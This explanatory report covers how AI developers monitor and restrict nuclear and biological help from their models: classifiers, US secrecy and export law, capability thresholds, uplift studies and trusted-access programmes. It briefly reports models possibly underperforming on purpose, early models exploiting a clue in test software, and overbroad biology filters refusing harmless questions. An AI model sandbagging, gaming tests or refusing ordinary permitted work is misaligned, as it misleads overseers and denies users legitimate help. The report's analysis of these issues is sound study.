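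The harm from a false flag depends on what happens next. If the filter blocks the flagged conversations, 9,999 people don't get an answer. If it only alerts the company, those people may never know, though someone may read their private conversations. When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was using it as an experimental monitor on a percentage of Claude's traffic. This limits both the harm from false alarms and the protection. A filter that monitored a tenth of the hypothetical million conversations would catch only nine or ten of the 100 concerning ones.

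A second check can reduce false flags. Suppose it clears 99% of the false flags in the first row of the table and keeps 90% of the correct ones. Reviewers would then have about 100 false flags and 86 correct ones, so nearly half of the conversations they read would be concerning. However, the second check would also wrongly clear nine concerning conversations that the first had flagged.

### What happened after deployment

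Anthropic found a similar approach useful with real users. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used another system, hierarchical summarisation, to review several flagged conversations together, and the extra context helped it correctly identify them as harmless.

Anthropic had thought its initial result suggested that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. These false alarms don't directly contradict that claim because they concerned current events, but they show that the artificial prompts left out an obvious kind of harmless conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the test data.

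The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know about the new tool. This was a fairer test than if they had known, but their prompts were meant to look concerning, and a scientist in a weapons programme might try to make prompts look ordinary. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for it. Nobody can calculate the true detection rate from flagged conversations alone, because reviewers never see the ones the classifier missed.

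As of early December 2026, no other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier. Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt it. The Forum's January report mentions classifiers only as one possible safeguard and describes substantial uncertainty about what further measures the nuclear field needs. Other companies may use a version of the tool without saying so, or may have built their own, as several have for biology.

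### Is the danger real?

A sceptic could reasonably object that Anthropic has assumed, without showing, that Claude's answers would be dangerous. The classifier's test measured whether it could recognise worrying questions, not whether Claude could answer them usefully. If Claude's training data contained nothing about weapons beyond what is in textbooks, blocking its answers would make little difference. The NNSA may know whether this is the case, but it has not told the public. Poor answers during red-teaming would not prove that the safeguards work either, because the model may lack the relevant information.

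Anthropic's public threat model is also vague. A curious student, a terrorist group and a government with its own physicists would need very different help, and Anthropic has not said which of them worries it most or which step of a weapons programme Claude might make easier. The Frontier Model Forum still listed shared threat models among its future projects in January 2026, and it called its list of worrying abilities preliminary. Getting nuclear material remains the main obstacle, so even accurate answers might not bring most people much closer to a weapon.

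Anthropic argues for acting anyway as a precaution. It says that companies need to monitor this kind of knowledge closely as models improve, and that nuclear conversations are rare but high-stakes. This is a good reason to build a monitor before anyone has proved it necessary, particularly if it rarely interferes with honest users, but a weaker reason to block large numbers of questions.

Some vagueness is also hard to avoid, since a detailed public account of where a model could help would be useful to people trying to build a weapon. But the NNSA could probably say more without revealing secrets. For instance, it could say whether a model's best answers went beyond open textbooks, or let cleared experts from outside the project review the findings and publish their overall judgement. The Forum argues that nuclear experts can tell developers about credible threats without revealing sensitive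 details.

### Restricted Data

A model's answers could fall under nuclear secrecy law even if it learned everything from public sources. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category.

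According to Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whether it comes from a government laboratory or a student working alone. Most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, can face fines and prison. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

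In 1979, the US government went to court to stop the American magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and relied on publicly available information. The government conceded that the science was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. A federal judge accepted this argument with some apprehension and temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article.

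The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge's order was constitutional. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

Language models are especially good at combining scattered public facts. Zhang and Henderson therefore think there is a high chance that an answer explaining how to build a nuclear weapon would count as Restricted Data, even if every fact in it came from a public source. They add that the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer to examine a model's answers. If anyone can download a model, its weights might be secret from the start, because the developer could no longer filter its answers.

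They also point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case treated the publisher's "reason to believe" as more or less established once the government had shown that the information could cause harm. A developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks might find it especially hard to deny knowing about them. If courts accepted that argument, the law would discourage companies from testing for the danger and publishing what they find, which a regulator would want them to do.

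This reading of the law is plausible but untested. The 1979 order was one judge's preliminary ruling and does not bind other courts. Orders that stop speech before it happens, called prior restraints, face a very demanding test in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that the government has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They were considering a law to classify AI research, not a chatbot's answers to nuclear questions, but they also think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects text that people use language models to create.

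Anthropic can still filter Claude voluntarily, because the constitutional limits apply to the government and not to a private company. They would matter if the government forced every developer to use such a filter.

Zhang and Henderson doubt that secrecy is the best tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. The government classified his work, but he said he wanted to show that it needed to guard plutonium more carefully. His example supports putting more effort into later obstacles, such as obtaining plutonium, where an AI model's explanations are least useful.

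### Do export controls cover a model's answers?

Export controls might also apply, especially when the person asking is a foreigner. Stewart warned in 2024 that a chatbot's answer could break these rules. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the argument in much more detail. The United States controls technical information about military equipment under one set of rules and dual-use technology under another. Both sets of rules define what they control by its content, so it should not matter whether an engineer or an AI model produced it.

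According to the article, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably need an export licence. The Institute did not try to get around any safeguards. But it kept the categories secret and did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the tests can't show whether the models could help with a nuclear weapon.

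If the argument is correct, the company that runs the model is probably the exporter, because it decides who gets access. It could face civil liability even if a user tricked the model. Information that is already public is generally exempt, but an answer that combines public facts into something new might not be. The government made a similar argument against *The Progressive*.

Companies would find such a rule very difficult to follow. An expert may need hours to decide whether the controls cover a piece of information, and the answer can depend on the recipient's nationality and location. The same text might be legal to send to a Canadian in Canada but illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Even a perfect nuclear classifier could not verify a user's nationality, because it judges only what a conversation is about. Blocking everything that might need a licence would also block much legitimate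 work in aerospace, manufacturing and other fields. *Just Security* therefore recommends that the agencies issue guidance and concentrate on the most sensitive technologies.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to cover access to the models themselves. On 12 June it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including the company's own employees in the United States, use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government's main worry was hacking, after reports that people could get around Fable's safeguards. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. Since it couldn't separate users by nationality, it switched off both models for everyone. The department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump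 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The legal basis for the June order is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it did not yet have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

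The order does not settle whether an individual answer is an export. Mayer Brown considers a broad reading, under which foreigners would need a licence for many kinds of AI service, and a narrower one, under which the government was concerned only with these models' ability to produce material for cyberattacks. The narrower reading could extend more easily to nuclear answers than to help with email.

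Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks what should trigger such controls. The government could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something that other sources don't, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Officials may gradually adopt the second approach because it is easier to administer, since the first requires them to know what every other leading model can do.

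The choice would make a large difference for nuclear weapons. Textbooks already explain fission, so a model that only explains it well would fall outside the first kind of control but might fall under the second. A model that combined public facts into something nobody had disclosed, as the government said Morland had done, could fall under either.

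## How do developers decide that a model needs stronger restrictions?

Governments have only begun to work out what should trigger controls on a model, so AI companies still mostly decide for themselves. The largest ones have published rules that tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each applied their stronger biological safeguards for the first time. Each company did so because it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, although neither had shown that it had.

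### How a capability threshold works

A developer first describes how somebody might cause a catastrophe with a model's help, and works out which abilities the model would need. It then picks tests of those abilities and sets a warning score for each. If the model stays well below the warning scores, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If not, the developer looks for more evidence or applies stronger safeguards.

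Such tests are better at ruling out an ability than at proving it. A model that can't explain why a virology experiment failed probably can't coach a beginner through one, but a model that explains it well may still be a poor coach, as Active Site's laboratory trial suggested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, makes the same distinction and adds that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

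It is also hard to show that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Anthropic's public history of its policy (2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best answers. OpenAI also doubts that it could reliably detect GPT-6 Astra deliberately doing badly on tests. A low score is therefore reassuring only if it is well below the level that would call for stronger restrictions.

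People make the final decision, and they can weigh evidence other than test scores. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

### The current rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Their thresholds for weapons look similar at first:

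| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic training | The model can significantly help them make and use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | "High": the model can give them meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Specialists | The model can replace one of the few world-leading experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | "Critical": the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people |
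| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | No threshold, but a subject for research |

OpenAI calls the first group "novices" but defines them as people with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example. Both definitions fit a partly trained person better than they fit the English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

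The thresholds for specialists differ more. OpenAI asks whether a model can enable an expert to do something new and dangerous. Anthropic asks whether it can replace a type of expert so rare that there may be only hundreds in the world, on a team that already has millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs. A model that greatly helped such an expert without being able to replace her might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

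OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. Suppose each of five new models raises beginners' success at some task by 4 percentage points. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one might never see a worrying jump, even though the total gain was 20 points. Anthropic suggests a similar baseline for its specialist threshold, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

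The companies also differ in what they promise to do. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model it rates High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections for models that cross its first threshold and to extend them to more kinds of use for models that cross its second. It recommends considerably more for the whole industry, including enough security to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but does not commit to adopting these measures alone.

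Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to bringing the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI has a narrower exception. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than that competitor.

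Both sets of thresholds now largely omit nuclear and radiological weapons. In March 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its current policy mentions weapons development only as an example of research that AI might fully automate, and for now the company tests for such automation only in AI research. This may explain why its recent system cards contain no nuclear results. Anthropic can still filter nuclear conversations without a threshold, as it has done with a classifier it built with the NNSA.

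In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, citing official secrecy and the scarcity of fissile material. These reasons are much stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't need fissile material. OpenAI gives priority to nuclear research because it expects the harm from nuclear weapons to be much greater. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building either kind of weapon, and tests whether they do.

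OpenAI wrote its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet laws in California and the European Union. These laws cover incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as risks, but OpenAI still describes its two upper levels of CBRN ability only in terms of biological and chemical threats.

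Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows the same logic and calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its September 2025 version had a single level covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach that level if it could help people with low or moderate resources enough to severely increase the expected harm. The framework had no separate level for help given to experts.

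### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic said it did this as a precaution, because improving test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

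The evidence at the time was mixed. People using the model had written much better plans in Anthropic's trial, but an earlier laboratory pilot with only eight people had found no sign of uplift. Everyone in the pilot did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, even those with only the internet, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. Active Site's much larger trial, with harder tasks, later suggested the opposite.

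OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN uplift, which Google sets below the actual threshold.

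Active Site's novices did no better with AI, but it would be unfair to call these decisions mistaken on that basis. Nobody knew the result when the decisions were made, and it was evidence only against a very large effect. A company that keeps its safeguards after such a result still needs a reason that doesn't depend on the older models. The reason now is mostly that newer models are more capable.

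### Where the 2026 models stand

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution. Astra passed the warning score on three of four tests, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated, and Astra passed one of those two only when its refusals were counted as correct. The Virology Capabilities Test is the only test OpenAI still trusts that Astra clearly passed. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

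Astra passed none of the four tests for Critical. It came closest on a test of predicting which variants of a gene-therapy virus would assemble properly. It scored 0.53, nearly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below the provisional warning score of 0.60. Three of the four tests are new, and OpenAI set their warning scores after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI is retiring two older tests, partly because early versions of the model had found a clue to the right number of answers in a label in the test software. A more worrying result was that Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate workable protein designs within the limits of its design task.

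The only example of how OpenAI responds when a model reaches Critical, its highest threshold, comes from hacking. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards, strengthened its monitoring and security, and then released the model, so a model that reaches the highest threshold can still be released.

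Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, above its first threshold and below its second, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These two conclusions are compatible only because the second threshold is about replacing the rarest experts, so even very useful help for a team that already has good experts doesn't count towards it.

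Anthropic had revised that threshold on 26 May, shortly before it released the model, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. The change may be innocent, since people tend to notice the flaws in a definition when they first have to apply it to a difficult case. But outsiders can't tell whether the company would have reached the same conclusion if someone else had written the definition.

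In September, Anthropic reached the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards for the public version, Fable 5.1, unchanged. MCNAIR notes that this decision depended mostly on exercises with people, in which the model showed poor strategic judgement, produced weak original ideas and gave badly calibrated advice. The most recent automated test for the second threshold that MCNAIR identified dated from May. Exercises with people are probably better evidence than automated tests, but the groups were small and the results are open to interpretation.

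### Is precaution justified?

The main argument for adding safeguards early is that leaving them out could contribute to an epidemic that nobody can undo, while the developer can later remove any that inconvenience scientists unnecessarily. Anthropic adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered some of the material barriers in biology, so knowledge matters more than it used to. It still describes an AI-assisted attack as unlikely, and says its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

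Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. If it does, releasing it without safeguards adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 10 deaths a year, and safeguards that prevent half of the extra attacks would save five lives a year. They would be worth having if they caused fewer than five deaths a year in other ways, such as by delaying new treatments. If the chance of the model having the ability were 1%, the safeguards would save only half a life a year. So a developer that can't rule out the ability also needs some idea of how likely it is and how much harm the safeguards would do before deciding whether to use them.

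Critics also complain that the thresholds are too vague to settle whether a model needs stronger restrictions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, points out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. Among a million people with the right background, that could be anywhere from 100 people to all of them. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" are just as open to interpretation. Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research, and acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed it required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

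The same commentary argues that misuse in biology is relatively low-stakes for models that stay on a company's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and people would notice it, after which the company could withdraw the model. This is plausible for poisons but much less reassuring for a contagious virus, where the first successful misuse could also be the worst. Anthropic's experience with the chikungunya scientists also suggests that banned users sometimes come back.

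A more basic objection is that the companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results, and they lose money if a release is delayed. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people bypassing the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic did not need an independent body's approval to make the change.

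Outside checks have grown but are still limited. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its policy requires an outside review if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that can automate AI research. Its trustees can also ask for a review. Crossing a biological threshold does not by itself require one. OpenAI uses outside testers when it thinks they are warranted and they are available. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also says it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make promises it won't keep, and raises the concern that competitors will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

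### A statistical test for uplift

One way to reduce this vagueness is to decide in advance exactly how much uplift counts. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues proposed such a rule in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They work at Amazon, which develops its own AI models, and at the firm Nemesys Insights. They tried the rule on an unreleased model with 527 participants who had limited training in the relevant field. In biology, for example, participants needed at least one college-level course but could not have finished a degree.

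The participants wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. One group used only the internet, another also had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. Experts rated the plans' accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing who had used the model.

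The rule counts uplift as "material" only if at least one of these ratings passes two tests in both comparisons. The improvement must be statistically significant, and it must be at least 10% of the scale's length, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10. These tests exclude improvements that could easily be due to chance or are too small to matter.

Researchers who compare many ratings also need a stricter standard for each one. With 20 independent ratings and the usual 5% standard, a useless model would have a 64% chance of appearing to help on at least one. Gupta and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20, the P value for each rating has to be below 0.0025. Four invented results show how the rule would work:

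| Gain from scratch | Gain from revising | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points (P = 0.001) | 1.2 points (P = 0.002) | Material uplift |
| 0.6 points (P = 0.0001) | 0.5 points (P = 0.0001) | Too small |
| 2.0 points (P = 0.03) | 1.5 points (P = 0.01) | Could be chance |
| 1.8 points (P = 0.001) | 0.2 points (P = 0.4) | Helps only from scratch |

In the real study, the model passed in only one of the four fields:

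| Field | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical result illustrates why expert-sounding answers are a poor measure of uplift. The experts thought highly of the model's instruction, but the technical quality of the plans did not improve enough to count as uplift. The nuclear exercise was about acquiring and moving material, so its result does not cover weapons design.

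The radiological result is a concern for Anthropic and OpenAI because neither has a threshold for that kind of weapon. It comes from one model and from plans that nobody carried out, so it does not show that their models would do the same, but it is a reason to test them. Amazon's researchers responded to the result by training the tested model further and updating its content filter. When they repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the threshold for material uplift.

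Gupta and colleagues make the decision much easier to check, but someone still has to use judgement to choose the 10% figure, and a different choice could change the answer. An average can also hide gains among the people who matter most. If a model improved one plan in 20 from 2 points to 8 and no others, the average would rise by only 0.3 points, which would not count as material uplift under the rule.

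The rule also reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards when they couldn't rule an ability out, whereas this test finds uplift only when the evidence for it is strong. Suppose 45 people have the model and 90 don't, their ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the researchers compare 20 ratings. If the model improved one rating by a full point, the researchers would have less than a 40% chance of detecting it in the from-scratch comparison alone. A developer that always treated a failure to detect uplift as a sign of safety would release some models that do provide it.

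The test is better suited to deciding whether to keep a precautionary restriction. For that purpose, a developer would need to use the same data to check whether the whole confidence interval lies below the amount of uplift it considers dangerous. In the example, if the measured gain were 0.2 points, the ordinary 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to +0.9, which would rule out a gain of one point on that rating. A result can be non-significant without ruling out a gain that large.

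## How do developers restrict biology help while serving scientists?

Once a developer decides that a model needs stronger biological safeguards, it has to apply them without shutting out the scientists who could benefit most from the model. Companies that host their own models train them to hold back dangerous details, run classifiers on conversations, ban accounts that misuse the model, and give vetted scientists a version with fewer restrictions. This balance is hard to get right. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's biology filter sent even a question about mitochondria to a weaker model. A revision in August removed most of these false alarms, but professional biologists still need special permission to use the model for much of their work.

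### What each safeguard can see

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers used to train models mainly to either answer or refuse. This works badly for dual-use questions because the choice depends on guessing the user's intent. OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025, which focuses training on the safety of the answer instead. It penalises answers that break the safety rules, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards answers that follow them for being helpful. If someone asks about a dangerous pathogen, the model might explain how vaccines against it work but leave out laboratory steps. If even a general answer would be too risky, it should refuse and suggest something safer.

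General answers without protocols are enough for many people, including most students who want to know how a vaccine works. But a virologist whose experiment has failed often needs the details that developers have trained the model to leave out.

Classifiers work outside the model, so they can catch an answer that its training should have prevented. To build a classifier, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow and block. It then creates training examples that follow the rules and trains a small, fast model on them. OpenAI has described a two-step system in which a quick filter picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous. The slower model can be more careful because it reads only a small share of the traffic.

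Other checks happen after the conversation. In May 2025 Anthropic described more powerful classifiers that run offline and look for attempts to get around the safeguards. It also pays outsiders who report weaknesses. Reviewing an account can reveal a pattern that no single message would and may lead to a ban, but it happens too late to withhold an answer.

In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers, an early form of trusted access. Its staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organisations were legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well they protected information.

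| Safeguard | What it can take into account | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The whole conversation | Whether what users say about themselves is true |
| Classifier | The text of requests and answers | The purpose of the work |
| Account review | Patterns across many conversations | Anything done with another company's model |
| Trusted access | The user's identity, employer and stated project | A verified user's private intentions |

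Using several safeguards together helps. If training a model stopped 90% of dangerous requests and a classifier could catch 95% on its own, only one in 200 would get past both, assuming the two failed independently. But a request that looks like ordinary research may get past both for the same reason, so the combined protection is weaker than that calculation implies.

### The launch of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic decided this might no longer be enough, because well-resourced groups could use its models for very risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. For instance, its Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy better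 than specialised protein models did, even though Anthropic had not trained them for that task.

The company therefore released Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology blocked. When the classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called this a far better experience than a refusal. It admitted the filter was stricter than it wanted, and later said that waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

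Anthropic reported that its classifiers fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covers all its classifiers, including those for hacking and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and readers can infer very little from it about what biologists experienced. If biology came up in one session in 25 and the biology classifier flagged all of those sessions, the overall rate would be only 4%.

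The classifier soon flagged harmless questions. Silicon Canals reported that The Verge and Business Insider tested Fable 5 and found that "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8, as did questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier was flagging essentially the first message of new Claude Code sessions.

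The mitochondria example attracted attention because it was absurd, but it did little harm, since Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria well. The disease modeller had a more serious problem, because someone who chooses the best model for a long programming task and gets a weaker one from the first message loses most of the benefit of that choice.

### How Anthropic redrew the boundary

Anthropic replaced the classifier on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier.

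Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups, which are clearly harmful, dual-use, very probably harmless and clearly harmless. At launch, Fable 5's classifier blocked the first two groups and much of the third, as a safety margin. The new version's margin is much narrower, so Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and can give doctors and nurses more support with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by August was Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

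Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, is one of its examples of why the dual-use group is so hard to divide further. To develop the drug, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A description of the laboratory work alone might look alarming.

Moving the boundary alone would have let through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones. Anthropic says the new classifier is also better at telling them apart, and that it still "generally" flags harmful content and dual-use research. Anthropic does not say in the announcement how often it fails to.

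The best-known figure from the revision, a cut of about 85%, is also unclear because it has been applied to two different sets of requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported it for the model's biology blocks, which matches what Anthropic said in August about all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be true if nearly all the original fallbacks were for such harmless requests. Out of every 1,000 fallbacks before the revision, about 850 would then have disappeared, and the remaining 150 would include the professional research that Anthropic still restricts, so a molecular biologist might have noticed no improvement.

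A fallback also works only while the weaker model is safe to use with fewer restrictions, and the weaker models keep improving. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, reports results for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in making many drugs. Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, between Mythos 5.1 (79.1%) and Mythos 5.2 (85.1%). Unsurprisingly, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 stronger safeguards than earlier Opus models.

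One researcher ran into those safeguards within days. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how he asked several models about a routine way of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. A colleague who specialises in molecular biology scored the best answers from two of the open-weight models at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%.

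This test used one question and one grader, so it can't show which models are best at biology, but it does show that an honest user can easily switch to another model. The same researcher had earlier seen Claude refuse a basic question about the structure of DNA the same week it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Users will find it hard to plan around such a filter, and they have little reason to believe that a refusal reflects a real danger.

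### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

Anthropic mainly uses trusted access to serve people whose work its safeguards would still block. In June it planned to offer a small number of researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. The programme that followed, the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), is more cautious. It replaces the ordinary biology safeguards with more permissive ones meant for professional research and development, and keeps all the others. It covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

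Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by 1 September, when it released Mythos 5.1. At first, only a set of US organisations could use that model, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add more American and foreign partners. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only at that stage. Since Mythos 5.2 was released in November, life scientists have been able to apply through the LSVP to use its advanced abilities, and Anthropic grants access to organisations that pass its checks.

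AI models that can design proteins are obviously attractive to drug developers. Outside laboratories tested proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed for 12 targets, and nearly half attached to their targets. Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10 to 15%. Its own protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 had made parts of their work around ten times as fast. These are a company's results for its own product, and a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine. But the results are in molecular design, one of the three subjects that Anthropic named as restricted in Fable.

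Access also comes with monitoring. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic required 30-day storage of all conversations with its Mythos-class models, including those on other companies' platforms. Storage is still the default for Mythos models, but some customers are now exempt. The company says it doesn't train models on the stored conversations, records every time an employee looks at them, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases. Storing them lets the company look for attacks spread over many requests and for false alarms.

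Thirty days of data retention may be too long for a company with unpatented molecules or a hospital with patient records. Anthropic is introducing an alternative in stages. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system keeps conversations in the customer's own cloud storage, runs automated checks there and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets customers eligible for it use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic mentions an exception only for eligible cybersecurity customers who already have a zero-retention agreement, and none for life scientists.

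### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has more tiers of access for biologists. It offers vetted organisations fuller answers from its ordinary models, and has built a separate family of models, GPT-Rosalind, for life sciences research.

| Programme | Models | Who can get access |
|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Vetted life scientists and organisations |
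| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | OpenAI's ordinary models | Organisations with a verified identity and a suitable research purpose |
| GPT-Rosalind, Discovery tier (OpenAI) | Rosalind 5.5 | Approved organisations doing everyday scientific work |
| GPT-Rosalind, Research tier (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review |

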